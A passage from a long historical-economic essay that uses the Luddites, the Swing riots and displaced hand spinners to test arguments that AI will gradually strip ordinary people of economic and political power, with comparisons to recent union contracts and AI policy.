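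In several of these cases, too, workers had tried to use the law shortly before Parliament suspended or repealed it. MPs could tolerate an old statute as long as it cost employers little. Trained weavers invoked the woollen statutes shortly before Parliament suspended them, Scottish workers went to court over wages shortly before the repeal of 1813, and the petition to enforce apprenticeship came the year before Parliament abolished the requirement.

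This history therefore gives little support to the strict form of the premise. Parliament withdrew protection from people the economy still needed, mainly because its members had come to think such protection harmful and because influential employers wanted it gone. Legal safeguards could likewise disappear well before AI can do most people's jobs. But there is also some reason for hope, because if legislators' beliefs decided the matter in 1814, legislators with different beliefs might protect people whose work nobody needs.

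### Voters and AI

The weavers learned that petitions achieved little without votes behind them. Acemoglu and Johnson write that the weavers' anger at Parliament's failure to respond increasingly turned into demands for wider representation, and that this lay behind the huge reform meeting in Manchester in 1819.

The greatest weakness of the comparison is that nearly all adults in today's democracies can vote. William Smith could dismiss 300,000 signatures because few of the signers could vote against him or his colleagues. An MP who dismissed 300,000 voters today would take a bigger risk. The repeals therefore cannot show what happens to voters who lose their economic importance.

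Retired people are a better test of the premise. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and are wary of cutting them. This counts against the premise but isn't conclusive, because the money comes largely from people who are still working and expect to grow old themselves. A government with few workers to tax would have to raise the money from the owners of AI, who might have the means to resist.

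Current AI law gives workers much less protection than the statutes of 1563 did. Most of it deals with matters such as dangerous systems, privacy and faked images, and does not regulate pay or jobs. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires employers to tell workers before using certain high-risk systems on them, but this requirement does not give workers a right to prevent that use. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to limit employers' reliance on software when disciplining or dismissing people, but the governor vetoed it.

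An Illinois law of the same year is closer to the ban on gig mills. It forbids the use of AI to provide psychotherapy, though licensed therapists may use it for paperwork. Officials defended the law as protecting both patients and therapists' jobs. The knitters had similarly objected to cut-up stockings both as bad goods and as a threat to their living.

Minimum-wage laws, which the cotton weavers never got, are now common. They would help if people displaced by AI competed for the remaining jobs, as the spinners did when they crowded into weaving. They would do little for someone whose work AI could do for less than the minimum wage. In that case, Perceval's warning that employers would keep fewer people would apply more strongly than it did in 1808.

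The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative concludes from the same history that workers will need both political and bargaining power to get a share of what AI produces. People give up little under a law like the one in Illinois while human therapists are better than the software, or while people believe they are. The law would be harder to keep if AI therapy became good and very cheap, and patients, insurers and software companies all asked the legislature to repeal it.

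## What machine breaking and strikes could win

Workers whom Parliament turned away could still strike or riot. The resistance premise holds that people who lose by a change cannot stop it, and shearing frames, power looms and threshing machines did all come into general use eventually. But Hobsbawm thought that whether the machines spread was the wrong test for many machine breakers. Some men broke old stocking frames to press their demands over piece rates rather than to stop a technology, and sometimes they got the rates they wanted.

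### Bargaining without a strike fund

Workers engaged in what Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot" destroyed whatever would hurt an employer most, which was not always a machine. At Melksham in Wiltshire in 1738, weavers cut the lengthwise threads in a clothier's looms because he had lowered his rates. Griffin describes a miners' strike at Long Benton, near Newcastle, in 1789, when men wrecked the pithead gear and smashed pumping engines at other collieries. The pumps had not put anyone out of work, and deep mining would have been impossible without them.

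An ordinary strike works if the strikers can hold out and nobody takes their place. Weavers and knitters scattered through hundreds of cottages had no strike fund, and a merchant could get by if enough of them kept working. Breaking a frame stopped the work on it whether or not the knitter wanted to stop. A mine owner could not run the mine with strike-breakers while his winding gear was broken. Hobsbawm thought riots and marches from village to village also helped keep strikers united when solidarity was not yet a habit.

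The method suited sudden disputes, such as those over a cut in rates, and the time of year when all the miners' contracts came up for renewal. It was less useful for keeping untrained people out of a trade, which required steady pressure all year. The cotton weavers' main problem was untrained people entering their trade, so breaking even a great many looms might not have solved it.

Often the threat of destruction was enough. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think owners on the Tyne and Wear could cut wages without risking the destruction of their mines and machinery. Randall (2006), in *Riotous Assemblies*, quotes a letter signed in Ned Ludd's name warning its recipient that if the Luddites had "the Trouble of coming so far" they would burn down his buildings as well.

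A rumour could have the same effect. Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* draws on the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, who farmed near Wakefield. In April 1812 many of his neighbours took down their threshing machines because they had heard that the Luddites would come for them next. Tomlinson thought this would only encourage the labourers. He left his machine up, guarded his corn stacks with a gun until nearly one in the morning, and then threshed for two days without trouble. About a week later, somebody burned a threshing machine in a barn six miles away.

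In the bargaining formula used for the handloom weavers, such threats raise c, the employer's cost of having a machine do the work. A threshing machine cost about £90 in 1808. If a farmer thought he had a one in ten chance of losing it each year, the risk cost him an average of £9 a year, not counting the risk to his barn and corn. At an assumed wage of ten shillings a week, £9 would have paid a man to thresh by hand for eighteen weeks. Labourers could therefore make the machines a poor investment by breaking only a few of them, at least for a farmer who saved little by using one.

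### Machines that nobody minded

Even workers who wanted to get rid of a machine seldom opposed machinery in general. Hobsbawm argued that they cared about keeping their jobs and their customary standard of living, which he took to include freedom and dignity as well as wages. Printers put up little resistance to power presses after 1815, but they fought the later typesetting machines, which threatened to push them into lower-grade work. Coal miners were known for rioting, but they mounted no important movement against blasting with explosives, because it did not change the position of the men who cut the coal.

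Around 1800, weavers in the West of England organized against extra workers, while shearmen there organized against machines. Hobsbawm thought both campaigns aimed to control the supply of labour.

### The record of gains

Hobsbawm judged that rioting was at least as effective as any other means that weavers, seamen and miners had before national trade unions, though he added that this was "not to claim much". Workers without scarce skills were nearly always on the defensive, so he counted it as a success if they stopped their wages from falling.

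Weavers in the West of England did better than that in 1726 and 1727. After clothiers cut piece rates and demanded longer cloths, weavers marched through the cloth towns, broke into the houses of masters and strike-breakers, and spoiled wool and cloth. In Griffin's account, a sympathetic magistrate arranged a truce that lasted two days, and government commissioners later took the weavers' side. Ministers in London regretted that the clothiers had provoked the men by having rioters arrested. Parliament sanctioned an agreement that, according to Hobsbawm, gave the weavers very much what they wanted in return for a perfunctory apology. But by 1756, Gloucestershire clothiers were refusing to pay legal rates.

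Northumberland miners burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. In 1765 they smashed machines and set coal on fire, and won the freedom to choose their employer when their yearly contract ended. That freedom may have been worth more than the pay rise, because a miner who could leave for another pit was in a stronger position every time he bargained. The Manchester cotton spinners of 1818 complained that their employers had taken this freedom from them.

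Workers also delayed some machines. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies from being widely used there until the late 1780s. After the Wiltshire shearmen's campaign of 1802, only the keenest factory owners used gig mills and shearing frames for the next several years. Petitioners claimed in 1816 that the town of Trowbridge had had neither machine during the war and that their number was now "Increasing Every Day". They had a reason to exaggerate the change, but even a ten-year delay covered a large part of a shearman's working life.

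Gains in pay were usually shorter-lived. In 1808, after the Commons had dropped the minimum wage proposal, cotton weavers around Manchester struck for a fortnight and won a rise of 20 percent, which they lost when trade slackened in late 1810. In March 1811 a public meeting in Nottingham condemned the frame breaking but resolved to restore the knitters' old piece rates, which calmed most of the knitters for a while. Later agreements failed because some hosiers broke them, and each time the frame breaking resumed.

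### Threshing machines and the rising of 1830

The Swing riots are the best case for machine breaking and the one economists have measured most carefully. The labourers had other grievances too, so Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how much the machines mattered. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, typically because a farm with one was for sale or to let. They added machines recorded in farming surveys and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of the others.

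That comparison alone does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to test whether machines caused riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils, so parishes with less clay tended to have more machines. Nobody chose how much clay lay under a parish, so these differences in machine numbers did not depend on the mood of the labourers.

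After allowing for other differences, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 extra riots for each extra machine. The estimate rises to 6.6 when Caprettini and Voth also allow for differences between regions.

This effect is surprisingly large, given that the average parish had 0.3 riots. That is probably partly because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had carried advertisements for one in only 36 of them. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each machine, advertised or not, would be nearer 0.7 of a riot, which is still substantial.

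The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. In support of this, Caprettini and Voth found that parishes on light soil had not been more riotous before 1830 and did not spend more on poor relief. Wheat parishes might still have differed in some way the researchers could not measure, such as how many men farmers laid off each winter.

Whether labourers had other ways to support themselves seems to have mattered too. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, presumably because men who lost threshing work could look for jobs in the towns. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept cows or sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them.

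### What the labourers kept

Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* that the farm labourers were the most effective machine breakers of the century. "The real name of King Ludd was Swing", they wrote, in a line quoted in Randall's retrospect. Griffin agrees that the rioters' greatest success was probably against the machines. Many farmers who repaired or replaced their threshing machines suffered arson attacks in the following months and years, and in many districts the machines did not come back into general use until about 1840.

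The agricultural historian Collins adds that many farmers put their machines away to placate the labourers, or because their landlords told them to. He finds that employers were still acting on the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s. When the machines returned, many farmers at first used them only for wheat and left the barley to men with flails, to avoid putting too many out of work at once.

Higher wages were less lasting. By 4 December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were marching to the magistrates to complain that their parish had gone back on its agreement. But some landowners began letting small plots to labourers, and Griffin treats 1830 as the effective start of the allotment movement. The authorities responded to the unrest by hanging 19 people and transporting about 500.

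But farmers also had their own reasons to do without the machine. They paid for poor relief through local taxes, so a man they put out of work in winter still cost them money. Collins quotes a Northamptonshire farmer who used his machine only when his men had other work they preferred, because the parish was populous and always short of employment. In some places the parish paid farmers to use the flail. The machine spread faster after 1835, when farms needed more labour, and especially after 1850, when people were leaving the countryside. With so many men looking for work in the early 1830s, some farmers would probably have kept using the flail even without the riots.

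One way to separate the two explanations would be to compare places with similar wages, with and without riots. In a 2017 version of their paper, Caprettini and Voth reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. That supports Hobsbawm and Rudé, but the published article omits the result. It seems fair to attribute several years of delay in many districts to the rioters, and some of the remaining delay to cheap labour.

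### How much credit the rioters deserve

Some employers were glad to see the machines go. The magistrates' clerk at Hindon in Wiltshire reported in 1830 that where crowds had not destroyed the threshing machines, farmers had left them out in the open to be broken. At Ditchingham in Norfolk in 1822, a farmer named Goose bribed men to break one. Small farmers often could not afford the machines that big farmers could, so a small farmer could gain by having his neighbour's machine broken. Hobsbawm admitted that he could not tell how much of the delay was due to the workers and how much to employers who also disliked the machines, but he gave the workers credit for acting first.

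Later historians have also questioned his description of riot as a kind of trade unionism for people who had hardly any unions. Griffin points out that the Wiltshire workers had a union of sorts in 1802, and the Yorkshire croppers had a strong one. But Roberts found that neither unions nor appeals to the law were central to the frame breaking in the Nottinghamshire villages. Navickas objects to treating machine breaking as a backward stage on the way to proper unions. Workers used it alongside strikes and negotiation, and usually chose their targets with care.

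If the same people struck, petitioned and rioted in a single dispute, it is hard to say which tactic made the employer give way. Nobody has a full count of disputes either, so the overall success rate is unknown. Hobsbawm's impression was that about half of the recorded disputes involving the miners, sailors and keelmen (who carried coal in small boats) of the North-East ended in victory or an acceptable compromise.

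The successes have some things in common. Many of the employers were small and lived near the people they employed. The small dressers around Huddersfield gave up their shearing frames within weeks, whereas William Cartwright could fortify his mill at Rawfolds. The targets were expensive and hard to move or hide, like a threshing machine in a barn or the engine at a pit. Neighbours also kept quiet. In Nottinghamshire, officials and hosiers set up a £2,000 fund to reward informers. Yet according to Hobsbawm, nobody denounced a single Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

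Workers were also more likely to win if the government stayed out of the dispute or leaned towards them, as it did in 1727. By 1812 it was sending thousands of troops to protect machinery. The machine also had to be only slightly better than hand work, so that an owner lost little by giving it up. Owners had more reason to defend a power loom in 1830 than in 1803.

### Would people resist AI?

Jedlička, writing in August 2026, uses the Luddites and the Swing rioters to argue against the gradual disempowerment thesis. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe plenty of feedback that worsens disempowerment and none that restrains it. He thinks people will decide who is to blame for what AI does to them, and some will organize. He imagines a conflict between those whose living depends on the AI industry and those who have lost work or freedom because of it. He also thinks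 that today's displaced workers may be better placed to organize than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled professionals.

The evidence from 1830 supports him on the likelihood of unrest. Riots were more closely linked to machines where labourers had little other work to go to, and if AI could do most kinds of work, few places would offer displaced people an alternative. (He is less accurate when he describes the Luddites as protesting against power looms, which was mainly true of Lancashire and Cheshire.)

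Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this, because their argument allows for resistance, as long as it fails. England in 1812 was full of conflict, and the croppers still lost their trade. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of these movements was often short-lived. Many other workers displaced by machines never resisted.

He argues more convincingly that resistance can change the course of events without stopping the technology. When threshing machines spread again in the later 1830s, farms needed more labour, and by the 1850s many villagers had left. To the extent that the riots caused the delay, they postponed the loss of winter work until it did less harm. A similar delay would help people facing AI if new jobs or forms of support arrived in the meantime. If demand for human work kept shrinking, they would face the same loss later with less bargaining power.

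### Bargaining over AI since 2023

Little of what made machine breaking effective is available to people whose work AI can do. An insurance clerk's employer typically rents software that runs in a guarded data centre hundreds of miles away, and the supplier has other copies. Jedlička mentions attempts at sabotage by data poisoning, or planting misleading material for AI systems to learn from. That might trouble an AI company, but it gives the clerk no particular leverage over the employer about to dismiss her.

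She may, however, have a legal right to strike, which English workers lacked in 1812. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract they won, text produced by AI does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit. Studios may not require writers to use AI, and must tell writers if any material they give them was produced by AI. The contract does not ban studios from using AI, and it left open whether they could train AI on writers' scripts.

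Screen actors struck for 118 days in the same year. Studios now need an actor's consent to make a digital replica of her and must pay her to use it. They must also notify the union and give it a chance to bargain if they want to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a person.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts bargained over automation more broadly. They went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a 62 percent pay rise over six years. The contract they ratified in February 2025 runs until 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but lets employers bring in some semi-automated machinery if they protect jobs.

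Hobsbawm noticed a similar variety in the nineteenth century. In most industries, unions gradually stopped trying to keep machines out and tried to "capture" them instead, so that their own members would work them on union terms. The writers and actors bargained mainly for terms of this kind, while the dockworkers still managed to keep some machines out. Dockworkers have unusual leverage because a port cannot move and every day of a stoppage holds up goods for the whole country. Donald Trump also publicly took their side on automation in December 2024, shortly before he returned to the presidency.

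Most workers have nothing like this. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and when office staff strike, their employer can often send the work elsewhere.

Later events showed some limits of the Hollywood contracts. The writers' union counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 percent fewer than in the season before. The strike and the studios' cutbacks after the streaming boom probably explain most of that fall, so it is poor evidence that AI took the jobs. But the contracts' rules on AI could not stop studios from making fewer programmes. The writers' and actors' contracts also ran only until the middle of 2026, so the unions had to bargain over the same protections again within three years.

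In September 2025 a production company promoted Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", and the actors' union protested. A rule that studios must ask actors before copying them offers little protection against a character that does not copy any particular person, and a union contract does not bind companies that never signed it.

Video game performers dealt most directly with the danger that AI will make strikes useless. They struck from July 2024 until June 2025, largely over AI. Their new contract lets them suspend consent for the use of their digital replicas during a strike, so that a company cannot use the replicas to generate new material. This gives performers leverage as long as the company wants their particular voices. A company content with a synthetic voice that belonged to nobody would not need their consent and could carry on through the strike.

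## Competition, timing and division: why mechanization was not stopped

Even when workers kept a machine out of one employer's workshop, his competitors could still adopt it. The competition premise is that firms and governments have to adopt a technology even if they are reluctant, because their rivals will. Many employers in the age of machine breaking were reluctant to mechanize, and some welcomed the machine breakers' help.

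### Employers who did not want the machines

Hobsbawm argued that most manufacturers first bought a new machine to avoid bankruptcy, and only a minority to make bigger profits. Early machines were expensive and rarely paid for themselves at once. A small master who made a decent living from hand work had little to gain from an invention that favoured richer men. In Rossendale, Lancashire, merchants and woollen manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them. In 1834 E. C. Tufnell, a critic of trade unions, accused many cotton masters of encouraging workers to strike against the first manufacturers to enlarge their spinning mules.

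An example with invented figures shows why employers who disliked machines might still buy them. Two manufacturers sell the same kind of cloth, and each makes £100 a year in profit from hand work. If only one buys machines, he can cut his prices and take some of his rival's customers, so he makes £130 and his rival makes £40. If both buy machines, prices fall, neither wins customers from the other, and both have machines to pay for, so each makes £70. The table lists the first manufacturer's profit first.

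| | Second keeps hand work | Second buys machines |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps hand work | £100, £100 | £40, £130 |
| First buys machines | £130, £40 | £70, £70 |

Each man does better by buying, whatever the other does. Buying raises his profit from £100 to £130 if his rival keeps to hand work, and from £40 to £70 if his rival buys too. So both buy, and both end up £30 worse off than if neither had. They could promise each other not to buy, but each would gain £30 by breaking the promise, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

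Machine breakers could change the result. Suppose anyone who installs machines loses an average of £35 a year to attacks. Buying machines then earns a master £95 instead of £130 if his rival holds back, and £35 instead of £70 if he doesn't. Hand work is the better choice in both cases, so each master keeps his £100. Men like those Tufnell complained of may have understood this well.

The threat fails if one of the manufacturers is out of the crowd's reach. He buys machines, and the other is left with £40.

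### The Leicester ban

*The Leicester Riots of 1773 and 1787* (Wykes, 1978) describes how two leading Leicester manufacturers, John Coltman and Joseph Whetstone, went into partnership with the inventor Joseph Brookhouse. Brookhouse had invented a machine for spinning worsted, a woollen yarn that the town's knitters used. The hand spinners objected, and one of the partners offered to limit the number of spindles for two years, and even to set the invention aside until competitors had adopted similar machines.

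The offer did not reassure the spinners. In December 1787 crowds attacked the partners' houses, burned a machine at Market Harborough, and injured the mayor so badly that he died the following year. According to Coltman's son, the magistrates refused to protect the partners until they promised not to spin worsted by machine within 50 miles of Leicester. The magistrates may have sympathized with the spinners, but there were other possible motives. The partners were religious dissenters and opponents of the town corporation, and some members of the corporation were hosiers who did not want a new invention to make their methods obsolete.

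Leicester went on spinning worsted by hand for more than ten years, which kept its spinners in work, but manufacturers developed the machine in Nottinghamshire, Warwickshire, Worcestershire, Yorkshire and Aberdeen. When Leicester's spinners could not make enough yarn, its hosiers had to send to those places for it. Much of Nottinghamshire and Warwickshire is within 50 miles of Leicester, so the ban can't have had much force outside the town.

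Robert Peach, a hosier standing in for the mayor, seconded a motion to ask Parliament for a national ban, which would have prevented production from moving to the next county. But employers could still point to rivals abroad. Sixty-one firms of Leeds merchants defended machinery in a public letter in 1791, which the Modern History Sourcebook reprints as *Letter from Leeds Cloth Merchants*. They wrote that they sold mainly to foreign customers and competed with countries where labour cost half as much. They also praised the amazing success of the cotton trade, so they evidently hoped that machines would make them richer as well as keep them in business.

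That hope counts against the premise. In the invented example, machines leave both manufacturers poorer, but in a trade growing as fast as cotton, cheaper goods could bring in enough new customers for every manufacturer who adopted the machines to gain. An employer who blamed his competitors might have wanted the profit. Hobsbawm gives only a few examples of reluctant employers, and nobody knows how many there were.

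Employers could also compete with a machine by paying their hand workers less, as manufacturers who still put out work to handloom weavers did in the 1830s. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". In cotton weaving that took decades, and the weavers bore the cost through lower pay.

### Good years and bad years

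Workers had the best chance of stopping a machine when it first arrived, before anyone made a living from it. Hobsbawm pointed out that employers tended to bring in machines when trade was good and work was easy to find, so opposition was weak. By the next slump, employers had recruited new workers to run them. The hand workers could still break the machines, but it was too late to bargain over who would run them.

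Spinning machines spread through the cotton trade in this way. James Ogden wrote in a 1783 description of Manchester that no effort by manufacturers or workmen could have met the demand for goods without the machines. The power loom followed the same pattern forty years later. Factory weaving expanded rapidly in the boom of 1823 and 1824, but the great riots came in the financial crisis of 1826, when tens of thousands of factory weavers already depended on power looms for their wages.

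An earlier riot in Leicester shows the risk of introducing a machine in a bad year. In March 1773, after several poor harvests, two hosiers tried to introduce an improved stocking frame. According to rumour, one man could do the work of 60 on it, although a magazine correspondent had heard it was only a third faster than the old kind. The hosiers offered to demonstrate it in public, but before they could begin, a crowd seized the frame, paraded it around the town and pulled it to pieces. The hosiers then promised not to make any new frames that would reduce employment. Nobody in Leicester yet earned a living on the new frame, so no group of workers had a reason to defend it.

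Opposition could also fade once people were used to a machine. In 1786 Leeds woollen workers complained in a newspaper petition that scribbling machines had put about 4,000 men out of work (*Leeds Woollen Workers Petition*, Modern History Sourcebook). They counted 170 machines south-west of Leeds and assumed nearly as many in the other areas around the town. Five years later the Leeds merchants wrote that this machine and two others had each caused alarm at first, but that everyone in the trade would now fight to keep them. The merchants were not impartial, since they wanted people to accept cloth-dressing machines, but Griffin also found that people in Yorkshire came to accept the scribbling engine.

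Sometimes a machine spread so gradually that few people lost their jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) summarizes a study of English bootmaking that uses census records from 1851 to 1911. Machines eliminated 152,000 craft jobs in that time, and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Established bootmakers rarely lost their work, and the hand trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. Hobsbawm mentions that in the 1870s and 1880s hand bootmakers still had a specialized market that machines did not affect, which would have helped the older men carry on. Boys who went into other trades had no job to defend, and they may never have known that they would once have become bootmakers.

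### Who gained

Many people gained from the machines and had no wish to stop them. Millions bought cheaper cloth, and factory workers, many of them women and children, earned wages from the machines. Weavers also gained for a time. *After the great inventions* (2021), a study of cotton spinning, cites estimates that the real value spinning added to raw cotton fell sharply between the late 1780s and the early nineteenth century. This made yarn cheap and gave weavers a boom, so they had no reason to join the spinners in opposing spinning machines. By the time the power loom threatened the weavers, few people still spun cotton by hand.

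Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that the Luddites lost because the winners greatly outnumbered them. Britain had as many as a million textile workers, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, many of them skilled men. Hobsbawm, however, found overwhelming sympathy for machine breakers in all parts of the population. Both could be right, because neighbours who refused to inform on a Luddite did not necessarily campaign for him. Acemoglu and Johnson note that each family saved only a little on clothes. That was hardly enough to make people defend the machines, but it gave them little reason to help break them.

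Employers could also encourage division among workers. The Leeds merchants promised that if the new machines made work scarce, they would favor local workmen who had not opposed the machines.

### The hand spinners

The largest group to lose its work was the hand spinners, most of them women and children, who spun wool, cotton or flax into yarn at home. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain did this work around 1770, or 8 percent of the population. That is nearly three times the peak number of cotton handloom weavers. The historian Craig Muldrew estimates that there were over a million spinners by 1750. The figures vary because historians have to infer the number of spinners from the amount of fibre used and how much each person could spin, and many spun only part-time. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological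 unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), found that spinning employed up to a fifth of all women and children.

The cloth trade needed spinners but paid them badly. Allen has argued that spinners' rising wages prompted the invention of spinning machines, much as he argues that weavers' wages prompted the power loom. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, tested this with more than 2,500 wage observations from account books, workhouse records and other sources. They found that wages rose by only about 0.3 percent a year, and that around 1750 most spinners earned well below the 8 pence a day Allen had assumed.

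A merchant who needed more yarn did not have to pay more for it, because he could send wool to more villages. Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier, used about 400 spinners in 22 parishes. Merchants also bought yarn from workhouses. They needed spinners as a group but could easily replace any one of them, as was later true of weavers. Most spinners also had few buyers to choose from, and these buyers could act together to keep pay down, according to the Economic History Society's summary of *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*.

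Even this low pay could matter a lot to a poor family. A pamphlet of about 1794, which the Modern History Sourcebook reprints as *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, reported that a labourer's wife and four children could earn six or seven shillings a week at their wheels. A wheel cost two shillings, and children could start at age five. The writer visited a factory and judged that 20 girls there did the work of 2,000 women and children. In many counties with machines, no hand spinning was available, and families had only the father's pay to live on. Humphries and Schneider warn that outside observers often exaggerated what spinners earned, so six shillings may be too high for an ordinary week.

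In *Stranded spinsters* (2018), Humphries and Schneider explain why the new factories helped these women so little. Factory spinners earned perhaps twice as much as hand spinners had, but there were far fewer of them. Women had spun by hand in villages all over Britain, whereas the early mills were beside fast rivers in places such as the Peak District, and later ones were in the northern factory towns. The mills needed many women and children but few men, so whole families could not easily move there.

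Schneider reports that by 1851 factory spinning employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. In 1770, spinning had employed 8 percent. The population more than doubled between those dates, so the percentages slightly overstate the loss of jobs, but 1 percent of the 1851 population was still only about 200,000 people.

To find out what happened to the women, Schneider used a survey that the Poor Law Commission published in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent had little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent had none. Schneider also compared places in the survey with descriptions of the same places from around 1770. Women had spun in more than 40 percent of them around 1770 and in none by the 1830s. By then, half had little or irregular work for women.

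In a 1919 passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued that workers stopped opposing spinning machines after the riots of 1779 because expanding trade soon gave displaced spinners other work. Weaving, they wrote, "offered employment to any surplus labor from spinning".

This is reasonable for the cotton districts of Lancashire, but it can't be true of the whole country. Cotton weaving employed far fewer people than hand spinning had, and many weavers had never been spinners. A labourer's wife in Suffolk could not take up cotton weaving unless a merchant brought yarn to her village. But the survey can't show how much of the shortage of work in 1834 was due to spinning machines, because farms were also employing fewer women. Some parishes did mention the loss of spinning without being asked.

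With their own earnings gone, many women depended on men whose wages were too low to support a family. Humphries and Schneider write that people at the time widely blamed the loss of spinning for the soaring cost of poor relief. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Cunningham observed that the relief partly hid what had happened. It must also have made the spinners easier to ignore, since a woman without work became one more person supported by her husband's wages or the parish.

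Few records of organized resistance by spinners survive, and the Leicester riots are the best exception. The spinners' petition of 1788, *To the Nobility, Gentry, Magistrates, and Representatives in Parliament*, put their number in the town and county at 18,500. According to the petition, as quoted by Wykes, the trouble began when a manufacturer taunted a spinner that he would send all his work to the mill. She "stirred up the Sisterhood", and they stirred up the men. A handwritten note on one copy attributes the petition to a clergyman, so the wording may not be the spinners' own. The town prosecuted two people for the riots, both men.

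Spinners were scattered, and many fitted the work around farm labour and housework, which must have made it hard for them to organize. Historians may also have missed some of their resistance. Schneider points out that women's work left fewer documents than men's and that historians long underestimated it. Some spinners resisted privately by keeping back part of the merchant's wool. In 1780 a booklet proposed taxing spinning machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. The government did nothing for the spinners.

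### Rival firms and rival governments

Some company leaders describe their reasons for buying AI much as Hobsbawm described the purchase of early machines. In a survey reported by IBM (2025), 64 percent of chief executives said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only a quarter of their AI projects had produced the return they expected. This is good evidence of defensive buying, but a company can buy software early without dismissing anyone.

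*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a more drastic case, the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

Their paper describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which workers are also customers. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do her job for $30, a saving of $70. She recovers 30 percent of her lost pay from other work or benefits, so she has $70 less to spend. If workers spend half their income on this industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the one that dismissed her loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its competitors lose the rest.

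The model also assumes that each job is harder to automate than the last. If the saving is s, the lost sales are ℓ and there are N firms, each firm keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs it s − ℓ/N, which is $66.50 here. The firms' combined profit would be highest if they all stopped at s − ℓ, or $35. They automate nearly twice as much as that, even though every firm can foresee the result. A monopoly would stop at s − ℓ. Voluntary agreements fail for the same reason as in the example of the two manufacturers. Of the policies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem.

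The model applies only if workers are important customers of the firms that dismiss them. But the cotton trade exported much of its cloth, so manufacturers could impoverish their weavers without losing many sales. Firms that sell AI services mainly to other firms might be in a similar position.

Governments now make the Leeds merchants' argument about rivals abroad. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and said the United States was racing for "global dominance". The plan proposed keeping federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. The rivalry is real, since a month later China's government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. But a government that wants to avoid regulation for other reasons can also cite foreign competition, just as a manufacturer could.

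How far rivals can undermine a restriction depends partly on where the customers are. Leicester could keep a spinning machine out of the town, but its hosiers could buy machine-spun yarn elsewhere. A state that bans AI therapy can forbid companies to sell it to residents, wherever the software runs. A country would find it much harder to restrict AI in its export industries or army, because foreign customers and enemies don't have to follow its laws.

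An agreement to hold back is at least more realistic among a few governments or leading AI companies than it was among thousands of clothiers. In the example of the two manufacturers, an agreement would hold if each could inspect the other's workshop and if breaking the agreement cost a manufacturer more than the £30 he gained by it. Governments might be able to create similar conditions for large AI systems.

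### Lawyers, writers and officials

AI also threatens people with much more political influence than the croppers had. Transformer notes that lawyers, doctors, writers and accountants are a larger share of the population than ever before and have an outsized influence on politics and the media. It still expects their opposition to fail, for the same reason it says the Luddites failed. Law students may be angry if AI does the work of junior lawyers, but most people will be pleased to pay lower legal fees.

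In a reply published with the article, a reader objects that these professionals shape policy and regulation, so they can influence how AI spreads far more than the Luddites could influence machinery. Some already have legal protection. American states, for example, generally forbid practising law without a licence, much as the apprenticeship laws once kept outsiders out of a trade. Officials also help to write and enforce the rules on AI in government.

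Transformer's argument also depends on most people gaining more as customers than they lose as workers. That was probably true of cheap cloth, since most families did not live by weaving. If AI can do most kinds of work, someone who saves money on a lawyer may lose her own job as an accountant, and more people could lose than gain.

But workers threatened by AI may not lose out at the same time or feel that they share interests. Transformer observes that many graduates who now worry about AI barely cared when supermarkets installed self-checkout machines. Professions can also divide internally. A law firm that uses AI instead of hiring new recruits dismisses nobody, and its partners, who have the most influence with legislators, may earn more.

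## State force and the fear of revolt

Even workers who were too divided to stop a machine could frighten a government. The force premise is that fear of revolt has helped keep governments responsive, and that it will stop doing so once AI can do the work of soldiers, police and informers. The British state defeated the machine breakers by force, at great expense, but their riots probably helped pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote.

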